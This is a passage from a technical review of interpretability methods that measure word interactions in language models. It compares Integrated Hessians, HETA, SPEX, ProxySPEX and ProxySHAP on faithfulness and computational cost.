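| Words drawn jointly | – | 0.491 | 0.696 | 0.658 |

Integrated Hessians scores near chance. However, Jumelet and Zuidema ran it only with static baselines in this test, even though it had done better with samples of well-formed strings than with zeros in every formal language. Averaging over baselines drawn from real English sentences might have improved its score.

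A low ARR is also weaker evidence here, because a word's parent may not be the word it should interact with most. To reject "Mary saw himself", a model has to compare "himself" with "Mary", but the parent of "himself" is "saw". CoLA contains many unacceptable sentences, and it isn't clear that the parse of an ungrammatical sentence describes anything the model should use. Jumelet and Zuidema acknowledge that other interactions are likely to matter and warn against strong claims about faithfulness in this experiment.

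A high ARR could simply reflect the distance between words. English words often stand next to their parents, so a method that only favoured neighbouring words would probably score above 0.5. Jumelet and Zuidema do not report a score for such a method.

Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, computed STII scores for pairs of words in GPT-2 and BERT as the models predicted another word. Position was the dominant factor, and interactions weakened steadily as the two words moved further apart. Among pairs at equal distances, words that were closer in the parse tree still tended to interact more, especially in BERT. A test based on parse trees should therefore control for distance. Words in fixed expressions such as "break a leg" also often interacted more strongly than other pairs, which a test based only on parents would miss.

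One published example suggests that the parse tree is not the only reason for the low scores of Integrated Hessians. *Faith-Shap* (2022) compares several methods on a film review whose writer was "completely blown away". The top pair was "blown" and "away" for all three Shapley-based methods, but the top two pairs for Integrated Hessians both included a full stop. The example shows only that Integrated Hessians gives less plausible-looking scores on one text, but it is consistent with the method's weak results on RoBERTa.

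### The attribution generalisation problem

Results on the formal languages did not predict well which methods and baselines would do well on RoBERTa. Group ablation with jointly drawn replacements scored 0.938 on brackets but 0.491 on English, while SII with a zero baseline rose from 0.555 on brackets to 0.746 on English. With the zero baseline, Integrated Hessians scored slightly higher than both Shapley indices on brackets but far lower on English.

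Evidence that a method is faithful to a small, controlled model may not carry over to a large model of natural language. Jumelet and Zuidema call this the attribution generalisation problem. Madsen and colleagues raise the same objection to tests with artificial data, because a method's faithfulness depends on both the model and the task.

The mismatch could mean that the small tests do not predict faithfulness on RoBERTa, or that they do and RoBERTa relies less on dependency structure than Jumelet and Zuidema assumed. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations because nobody knows which interactions RoBERTa uses. Jumelet and Zuidema consider it premature to conclude that small tests are never predictive.

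The results are still useful for ruling methods out. Anyone using Integrated Hessians with a zero baseline on a large model has to explain why it should work there even though it fails to match brackets. A good score on brackets is much weaker evidence that a method will work on another model, because that model may be different.

### Later versions of the test

Jumelet's doctoral thesis, *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), reprints the experiments and addresses the problem of scale in its next chapter. The thesis uses a grammar with about 2.5 million rules, learned from half a million parsed sentences, to generate 7.5 million artificial sentences for training language models. These sentences are much closer to English than strings of brackets are, and every rule used to generate them is available for comparison. This approach could narrow the gap between the small tests and RoBERTa,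 but the chapter evaluates other interpretability tools, not the interaction methods.

*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) addresses the uncertainty about what a trained model has learned. Its experiments use tables of eight numbers instead of text, and run each explanation method twice. The first run explains the true function that produced the data, so any error comes from the method. The second run explains models trained on noisy samples from that function, so errors may also come from the model. A version for text could test each method on both Hao's hand-built networks and networks trained on the same grammar. *XAI-Units* (2025) also builds models by hand, including one in which a switch changes the weight of another feature, but it defines the correct scores by removing features, so it favours methods that resemble occlusion.

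Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, examine a small transformer that adds integers. Integrated Hessians assigns a main effect to a minus sign, although a minus sign should contribute nothing until a number follows it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn derived this misallocation, and here it appears in a trained transformer. This is only one example, and Baniecki and colleagues say that a rigorous comparison of methods would need faithfulness measurements, for which they cite Jumelet and Zuidema. Sun measures interactions between words in BERT quantitatively, but uses comprehensiveness and sufficiency rather than a known grammar.

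None of these tests includes Integrated Directional Gradients (IDG), the method that scores phrases. Jumelet and Zuidema say IDG could be adapted to their framework but leave this for future work, and the thesis still leaves it open. Baniecki and colleagues mention IDG only as related work.

We can estimate how IDG would perform from its formula, which adds two symbols' IG scores and divides the sum by the length of their combined difference vector. If all the IG scores are positive and all the symbols are equally far from the baseline, the symbol with the highest IG score is the top-ranked partner of every other symbol, and its own top-ranked partner is the symbol with the second-highest score. In a string with four matching pairs of brackets, at most two of the eight brackets could then have their true partner ranked first.

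## Finding word interactions in large language models

Jumelet and Zuidema tested interaction methods on strings of up to 20 symbols and English sentences of up to 14 tokens. A 1,000-token prompt contains 499,500 pairs of tokens and about 166 million groups of three. Measuring every pair by deletion would take 500,501 runs of the model.

Second derivatives have a similar problem. In a model with 4,096 numbers per embedding, a 1,000-token prompt becomes about 4.1 million numbers. The Hessian with respect to those numbers has about 17 trillion entries, roughly 2,000 times the number of weights in an eight-billion-parameter model. A program doesn't have to store the whole Hessian, but the shortcut described for Integrated Hessians still needs one extra gradient computation per token at each interpolation point, or 50,000 for 50 points.

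One recent method still uses second derivatives but does not score pairs of words. The main alternatives use no gradients and look for interactions in the model's responses to masked prompts.

### Second derivatives for single tokens

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, designed their method for models that generate text from left to right. It scores how much each earlier token contributed to the next one:

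Score of token i = Mᵢ × (β × Sᵢ + γ × Kᵢ)

- Mᵢ is the share of attention that flows from token i to the position of the prediction, weighted by the size of the vectors that attention carries. These shares add up to 1.
- Sᵢ measures how sharply the log-probability of the predicted token curves as token i's embedding changes.
- Kᵢ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's next-token probabilities shift when a neutral vector replaces token i.

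The weights β and γ are both 0.5 by default. None of the terms can be negative, so HETA doesn't show whether a token supports or opposes the prediction.

HETA estimates Sᵢ without writing out the Hessian:

1. Make a vector with random values of +1 and −1 in token i's positions and zeros elsewhere.
2. Multiply the Hessian by this vector, which takes about one extra gradient computation.
3. Keep the part of the result that belongs to token i, and add up its absolute values.
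4. Repeat with other random vectors and average the results.

Step 3 discards the interactions, because it drops the derivatives that link token i to other tokens. For the product function 2·x1·x2, the second derivative with respect to each variable alone is zero, so Sᵢ is zero for both variables even though the function consists entirely of interaction. The paper's appendix defines Sᵢ differently, as a sum over all of the token's rows in the Hessian, which would give each variable 2. But that total doesn't identify the other tokens. With either definition, HETA produces only one score per token and doesn't score pairs.

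The argument for using second derivatives is also weaker than it looks. Pramanik and colleagues point out that the gradient of ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2) is zero at (0,0), although larger inputs would raise the output, but the second derivatives there are zero too. They add that IG gives zero scores on the path from (−1,−1) to (0,0), but the output is 0 at both ends, so there is no change for IG to explain.

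In the experiments, HETA beat IG and every other method tested. The table shows results for GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, on LongRA, a dataset that inserts distracting sentences between related words such as "Japan" and "Tokyo". The first two scores come from the soft tests, which remove words at random with probabilities based on their attributions. The last two come from deleting or inserting tokens in order of importance. Higher scores are better.

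| Method | Soft comprehensiveness | Soft sufficiency | Deletion | Insertion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IG | 1.87 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Attention rollout | 0.41 | −0.01 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| ReAGent | 1.68 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| HETA | 10.3 | 2.31 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

HETA's soft scores are more than five times IG's, but its deletion score is only 15% higher. Huang and Chan showed that soft scores without their correction can depend heavily on how many words a method keeps, so the last two columns are better evidence.

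Much of HETA's advantage over IG doesn't depend on the Hessian. In one test, the researchers moved internal activations from a text with the relevant evidence into a text without it, and checked whether any of the top five tokens came from that evidence. This happened in 86% of cases for HETA, 77% for HETA without the Hessian term, and 52% for IG. The attention and masking terms account for nearly three-quarters of HETA's lead.

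Some of the other figures are hard to interpret. One measure is the share of attribution on relevant tokens minus the share on an irrelevant passage, so it cannot exceed 1, but HETA's reported scores range from 4.25 to 5.10. The runtimes are also doubtful. The paper reports 455 seconds for 1,000 texts with GPT-J, whether the texts are 512 or 1,024 tokens long. At 512 tokens, masking each token separately would take 512,000 runs of the model. Even if the runs shared the computation for all tokens before the masked one, they would need more than ten times the arithmetic that the single A100 processor could do in that time.

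For longer texts, Pramanik and colleagues use a simplified Hessian and overlapping windows of 512 tokens. They acknowledge that the windows may miss connections between distant parts of a text, which are often the connections a reader of a long prompt most needs.

### Writing a model's responses as a sum of interactions

The masking methods start from a table of outputs. A text with n words has 2ⁿ masked versions, and a Fourier transform rewrites the model's outputs on them as a sum with one coefficient for each group of words:

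F(S) = average over all masks of (−1)^(number of words in S that the mask keeps) × output

For a pair of words, multiplying the coefficient by 4 gives the Banzhaf interaction. This is the difference computed from four outputs, averaged over every selection of the other words. With only two words, there are no other words to average over, so the results match the interactions calculated earlier. The last function is XOR again.

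| Function | F(no words) | F({1}) | F({2}) | F({1,2}) | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x1 + x2 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2·x1·x2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| min(1, x1 + x2) | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −1 |
| x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −2 |

In general, the Banzhaf interaction of a group S is (−2)^|S| × F(S), where |S| is the number of words in the group.

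A 1,000-word text has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ coefficients, too many to compute one by one. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) assume that only a few are large and that each of those involves few words. Their method, Spectral Explainer (SPEX), therefore needs to find only those.

### How SPEX finds the large coefficients

One of Kang and colleagues' examples is the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words give "never" and "fails" positive scores, while SPEX identifies the double negative.

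As a simplified example, suppose a model outputs 1, for a negative review, if exactly one of "never" and "fails" is present, and 0 otherwise. A third word, "acting", has no effect. This function is the XOR of "never" and "fails", so apart from the constant, its only non-zero coefficient is −0.5 for the pair {never, fails}.

This example uses four of the eight possible masks. One keeps no words, and the others keep "never" and "acting", "fails" and "acting", and "never" and "fails". Their outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 0, in that order. Averaging these with the signs for {never, fails} gives (0 − 1 − 1 + 0)/4 = −0.5. But {acting} has the same signs on these four masks, so −0.5 is the sum of the two groups' coefficients, and either group could be responsible.

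We then flip "never" in every mask, removing it where it was present and adding it where it was absent. The outputs become 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the same combination gives +0.5. Flipping a word reverses a coefficient's sign only if the coefficient's group contains that word, so the large coefficient must belong to {never, fails}.

With three words this uses all eight masks and saves nothing. The savings come with longer texts, where SPEX works as follows:

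1. Combine eight random masks in every possible way to get a family of 256 masks.
2. Make further copies of the family, flipping a different set of words in each. An error-correcting code, of the kind used to repair damaged digital messages, determines which words to flip.
3. Run the model on all these masks and apply a small Fourier transform to each set of 256 outputs. Each result is the sum of many coefficients, but usually at most one is large.
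4. Treat the pattern of sign changes as a damaged message and decode it to find the words in the large coefficient's group. The code can correct some signs that smaller coefficients have disturbed.
5. Subtract each coefficient found from the other sums that contain it, which may isolate another large one, and repeat.

For a 1,000-word text, flipping one word at a time would take 1,000 copies of the original family of masks, but the code needs only 55. Together, the original and its copies make 56 sets of 256 masks. SPEX repeats this design with three independent families, for a total of 43,008 runs. That is less than a tenth of the runs needed to delete every pair of words, and SPEX can find interactions among roughly five words, not just two.

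SPEX is of little use for short texts. An 11-word sentence has only 2,048 possible masks, but SPEX needs 16,128 runs at its standard settings. If only interactions between pairs of words matter, deleting each pair in turn takes fewer runs than SPEX for texts of up to about 265 words.

### How well SPEX predicts masked outputs

The recovered coefficients form a simple model that predicts the original model's output for any mask. Kang and colleagues measured faithfulness as the R² of these predictions on 10,000 random masks per text. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always predicting the average output.

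*Integrated Gradients for Text* uses DistilBERT to classify film reviews and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to answer questions from two datasets, DROP and HotpotQA. DROP questions require counting or arithmetic, and the inputs are the words of a passage. HotpotQA questions depend on several Wikipedia articles, and the inputs are whole sentences. For generated answers, the output is a score based on the probability of the model's original answer.

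The pairwise column uses Faith-Banzhaf, which fits a score to every word and pair. Gaps mean that this was too expensive to compute.

| Task | Inputs per text | Best single-input scores | All pairs | SPEX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment | 8–15 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Sentiment | 32–63 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Sentiment | 256–511 | 0.62 | – | 0.76 |
| Sentiment | 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | – | 0.71 |
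| DROP | 32–63 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 | 0.48 | – | 0.55 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA | 32–63 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.53 | – | 0.63 |

Interactions clearly matter on the shorter DROP passages, where SPEX doubles the score of the best single-word method. The gain is smaller on the longest texts, where single-word scores explain most of what SPEX explains. SPEX leaves 29% to 45% of the variation there unexplained.

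The number of coefficients casts some doubt on the assumption that few interactions matter. SPEX found an average of 370 coefficients in reviews of 8 to 15 words, but only 82 in reviews of more than 1,000 words. A model is unlikely to use fewer combinations of words in a much longer text, and 82 coefficients are too few for each word to have its own. SPEX probably misses many effects that are individually too weak to detect. Kang and colleagues say that SPEX can fail when interactions are not sparse.

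In *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work that typically found 50 to 150 interactions per input. They use a different definition of interaction, and they study only a sample of the words in each prompt because exact extraction takes exponential time. Their figure is therefore weak evidence of how many interactions a full 1,000-word prompt contains.

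Zhang and colleagues also found that interactions among many words often cancelled each other out and rarely appeared in a second model. They call these interactions noise. But if the model uses them, an explanation that leaves them out is simpler but less faithful.

### Using SPEX to examine a wrong answer

SPEX needs only a model's outputs, so it works on models whose weights are private. Kang and colleagues applied it to GPT-4o mini with an altered trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track and pulling the lever might strain a muscle. The model wrongly classified the statement "You should not pull the lever" as false 92.1% of the time.

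Shapley values attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction that combined both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the problem. This interpretation is plausible, but Kang and colleagues don't report testing it.

One relevant check used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the last sentence, about not having stretched, although that sentence should make the correct answer easier. Removing the sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%. This supports SPEX's scores for the sentence but doesn't show which interactions within it were responsible.

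### Fitting trees to save model runs

Running a large model tens of thousands of times takes a lot of compute. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs by assuming that important interactions tend to contain smaller important ones. For example, if a group of three words matters, the pairs inside it usually matter too.

To test this, they took the word groups with the strongest coefficients found by SPEX and removed one word at a time from each. The remaining group was also among the strongest in more than 80% of cases. But the test used 20 examples each of sentiment classification and image captioning, with a BERT-type model and the image-text model CLIP, so it does not establish that the pattern holds in large generative models.

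ProxySPEX has four steps:

1. Run the model on random masks, each of which keeps about half the words.
2. Fit gradient boosted trees to the outputs. These are many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones.
3. Compute the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keep the largest, usually about 200.
4. If it improves predictions on held-out masks, re-estimate those coefficients from the original outputs.

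The third step needs no further runs of the language model. Take a tree for the product function that first asks whether word 1 is present. If not, it predicts 0, and if so, it asks about word 2 and predicts 0 or 2. At each question, half the sum of the two branches' coefficients gives those without the new word, and half their difference gives those with it. The second question by itself yields a constant of 1 and a coefficient of −1 for word 2. Combining this with the zero branch gives 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, as in the table of Fourier coefficients. (The ProxySPEX appendix prints the Banzhaf interaction as −2F(S), which would make the pair's interaction −1 instead of 2.)

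Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times n × log₂(n) masks. For a 400-word text, this is about 6,900 to 27,700 runs, compared with 35,328 for SPEX's standard settings. They report that ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many runs as SPEX for equally faithful explanations, and that its faithfulness is 15% to 25% higher than that of a linear model with one score per input. Total time fell only by a factor of about 3 with DistilBERT and 5 with CLIP, because fitting the trees also takes time. The speedup should be closer to tenfold when the model is slow.

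The assumption can fail for the double negative. In the simplified example, {never, fails} has a large coefficient, but neither word has one by itself. A decision tree chooses one word at a time, and splitting on either word alone does not improve its predictions, so in a long text it could easily miss the pair. Butler and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations with isolated interactions among five words.

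### Correcting the tree's mistakes

ProxySPEX computes the interactions of the trees, which may differ from those of the language model. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, address this with a method called ProxySHAP. It splits each interaction into two parts:

Interaction in the model = interaction in the trees + interaction in the trees' errors

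ProxySHAP computes the tree part exactly and estimates the error part from the same masked outputs. Each endpoint of a tree applies only when certain words are present and others are absent, and a simple formula gives its contribution to an interaction. In a tree for XOR, for example, one endpoint predicts 1 when word 1 is present and word 2 is absent. Its formula is x1 × (1 − x2) = x1 − x1·x2, so it contributes −1 to the interaction between the two words. The other endpoint that predicts 1 contributes another −1, for a total of −2. This calculation takes polynomial time and avoids the Fourier transform, whose coefficients can take exponentially longer to extract as the trees get deeper.

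Correcting the trees' errors is not always worthwhile. For Shapley interactions among k of a prompt's n words, with k at least 2, Thies and colleagues prove that the correction's variance is at most proportional to nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of masks. They recommend the correction when there are fewer than 30 inputs, or when the number of masks is much larger than nᵏ⁻¹. For groups of three words in a 1,000-word prompt, that would require far more than a million runs of the language model. The practical version of ProxySHAP therefore usually skips the correction on long prompts.

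Thies and colleagues tested ProxySHAP on 54 datasets and report lower error than ProxySPEX and the regression method KernelSHAP-IQ, often by orders of magnitude. Most of the datasets contain tables rather than text, and many of the models they explain are themselves boosted trees, which may favour a tree-based method like ProxySHAP. But ProxySHAP also had lower error on language models and other networks. The uncorrected version was best at explaining how CLIP matches images with captions, a task with about 60 to 72 inputs. The correction took about ten times as long and did not improve the results.

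For most datasets, the error is the distance from the exact interactions. It measures how accurately ProxySHAP calculates the chosen index, but not whether we can learn anything about normal text from the masks used to compute that index.

### Gradients and masks compared

The next table compares the methods on a 400-word text, treating each word as one token. The Integrated Hessians row assumes 50 interpolation points.

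| Method | Access | Scores | Computation | Inputs on which it runs the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated Hessians | Weights | Single words and pairs | 20,000 second-order gradients | Blends of words and baseline |
| HETA | Weights | Single words | 400 masked runs, plus at least 400 second-order gradients | The real text, and texts with one word masked |
| SPEX | Outputs | Groups of up to about five | 35,328 runs | Texts with about half the words masked |
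| ProxySPEX | Outputs | Groups of any size | About 6,900 to 27,700 runs | Texts with about half the words masked |
| ProxySHAP | Outputs | Groups of a chosen size | As many runs as the user allows | Texts with any share of words masked |

The masking methods need the probability of a particular answer. Some commercial services do not provide it, so being able to chat with a model is not always enough to use these methods.

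Masking avoids blended embeddings but still produces unnatural text. A random mask on a 1,000-word review almost always keeps between 450 and 550 words, so SPEX and ProxySPEX almost never test a text close to the original. Their scores are averages over texts missing about half their words, and an interaction that matters only when the rest of the review is intact may not show up. R² doesn't reveal this problem because it is measured with the same kind of mask. ProxySHAP is normally equally likely to keep any number of words, so it also samples nearly complete texts.

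The replacement token adds to the difficulty. Kang and colleagues used the unknown-word token for DistilBERT, even though it was trained with a mask token. Llama and GPT-4o mini have no comparable training with missing words. A diffusion language model such as Steerling-8B would suit these methods better, but neither the SPEX nor the ProxySPEX experiments include one.

The published comparisons for HETA, SPEX, ProxySPEX and ProxySHAP also don't include Integrated Hessians or Integrated Directional Gradients. The product function gives some idea of how Integrated Hessians might do. If we predict each masked output by adding up the scores of the variables and pairs that remain, IG's scores of (1,1) give an R² of 0.33. Integrated Hessians, with 0.5 for each variable and 1 for the pair, gives 0.83, and the interaction computed from four outputs gives 1. We can't test Integrated Directional Gradients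 this way without rescaling its scores, because they always total 1.
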